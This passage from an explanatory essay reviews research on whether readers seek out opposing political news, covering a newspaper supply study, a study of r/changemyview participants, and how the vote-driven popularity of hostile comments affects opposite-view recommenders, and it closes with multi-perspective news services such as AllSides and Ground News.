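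The newspaper's raw data would have been misleading, because it showed that people who clicked on more heated articles were more likely to subscribe. The negative effect appeared only in the election comparison. A site that judged opposing articles by whether their readers later subscribed could make the same mistake, since keen readers open more articles of every kind.

Yan and Miller also found that when the newspaper published more articles that went against a reader's earlier lean, such articles made up a larger share of that person's reading on all three kinds of question. People did not read fewer like-minded articles, so they read more political articles in total. Supply also mattered in Levy's experiment, where the outlets people were offered on Facebook substantially changed the slant of the news sites they visited.

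Yan and Miller conclude that reading of opposing articles rose at least one for one with supply, and that readers want balance. This is probably too generous, because they appear to measure supply as a share of all articles on a topic, but reading as a share of only the articles with a political lean. On economic questions, 8.3% of the newspaper's articles leaned left and 9.6% leaned right. If the left-leaning share had risen by 1 point, left-leaning articles would have gone from 46% to 49% of the articles with a lean. A right-leaning reader who ignored politics when choosing articles would therefore show a rise of nearly 3 points in opposing reading. The actual estimate was about 1.6 points. Readers clearly read some of the extra opposing articles, but this rough comparison gives no evidence that they sought them out.

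The rise also came mostly from people whose reading was already balanced. Putting more conservative articles on the homepage will probably lead Dana to read more of them if she already reads both sides, but it may do little if she reads only liberal articles. In that case, a recommender would need to do something the homepage did not.

### People who look for disagreement

Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, studied people who seek out opposing views. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, under strict civility rules. Efstratiou took members of four partisan forums, two on the left and two on the right, who had posted or commented on r/changemyview at least once. He matched each with a similarly active member of the same partisan forum who had not.

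Members of partisan forums who had also taken part in r/changemyview used less hostile language in those forums and shared news from less one-sided sources than members who had not. They also got fewer net upvotes (upvotes minus downvotes). The average gap ranged from 2.5% in r/Conservative to 19.2% in a forum for supporters of Bernie Sanders. The r/Conservative gap was small enough to be due to chance in some tests. For most members, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and the gap came largely from the most popular comments, which were more often written by non-participants.

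This doesn't show that debating opponents made anyone more civil or less popular. Calmer people may be more likely to join such a forum, and their comments may get fewer votes for being longer and harder to read. The setting also affects behaviour. *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (2021) cites research in which the same Reddit users used more sophisticated reasoning and asked more questions in two politically mixed forums than in two one-sided ones.

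The popularity gap is a practical problem for a furthest-neighbour recommender. Suppose Carl, one of Dana's political opposites, writes a fair-minded comment on gun control and another conservative writes an insulting one. If conservatives give the insulting comment more votes, a program that recommends their favourites will show Dana that comment instead of the one she might learn from.

People also seek out opponents for different reasons. For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Magu and colleagues interviewed Reddit users who discuss guns, and 13 said they were open to talking with people with opposing views. Some wanted to understand the issue better, and others wanted to change their opponents' minds. A site's operators could not tell these motives apart if they recorded only clicks and comments.

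### Services that show several sides

Some news services are designed to let readers compare political perspectives. AllSides, whose outlet ratings many of the studies above use, groups reports on the same event from left, centre and right outlets. Ground News groups coverage of a story, shows how many of the outlets lean each way and points out stories that one side has largely ignored. The Wall Street Journal's *Blue Feed, Red Feed* showed liberal and conservative Facebook posts side by side from 2016 until the newspaper retired it in 2019.

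Like the paired articles suggested earlier, these services don't need an estimate of the reader's politics, and because the articles cover the same story, the opposing one can't be about an unrelated topic. But outlet labels don't measure the quality of an individual article, and a reader can open the liberal version every time.

Usage figures alone would not show that such a service broadens anyone's reading. People who sign up probably already want to compare sides, like those who installed the tightrope-walker extension. A service may also close for lack of money even if it helped its users. A company could find out more by giving free access to a random half of applicants, then tracking what both halves read elsewhere.
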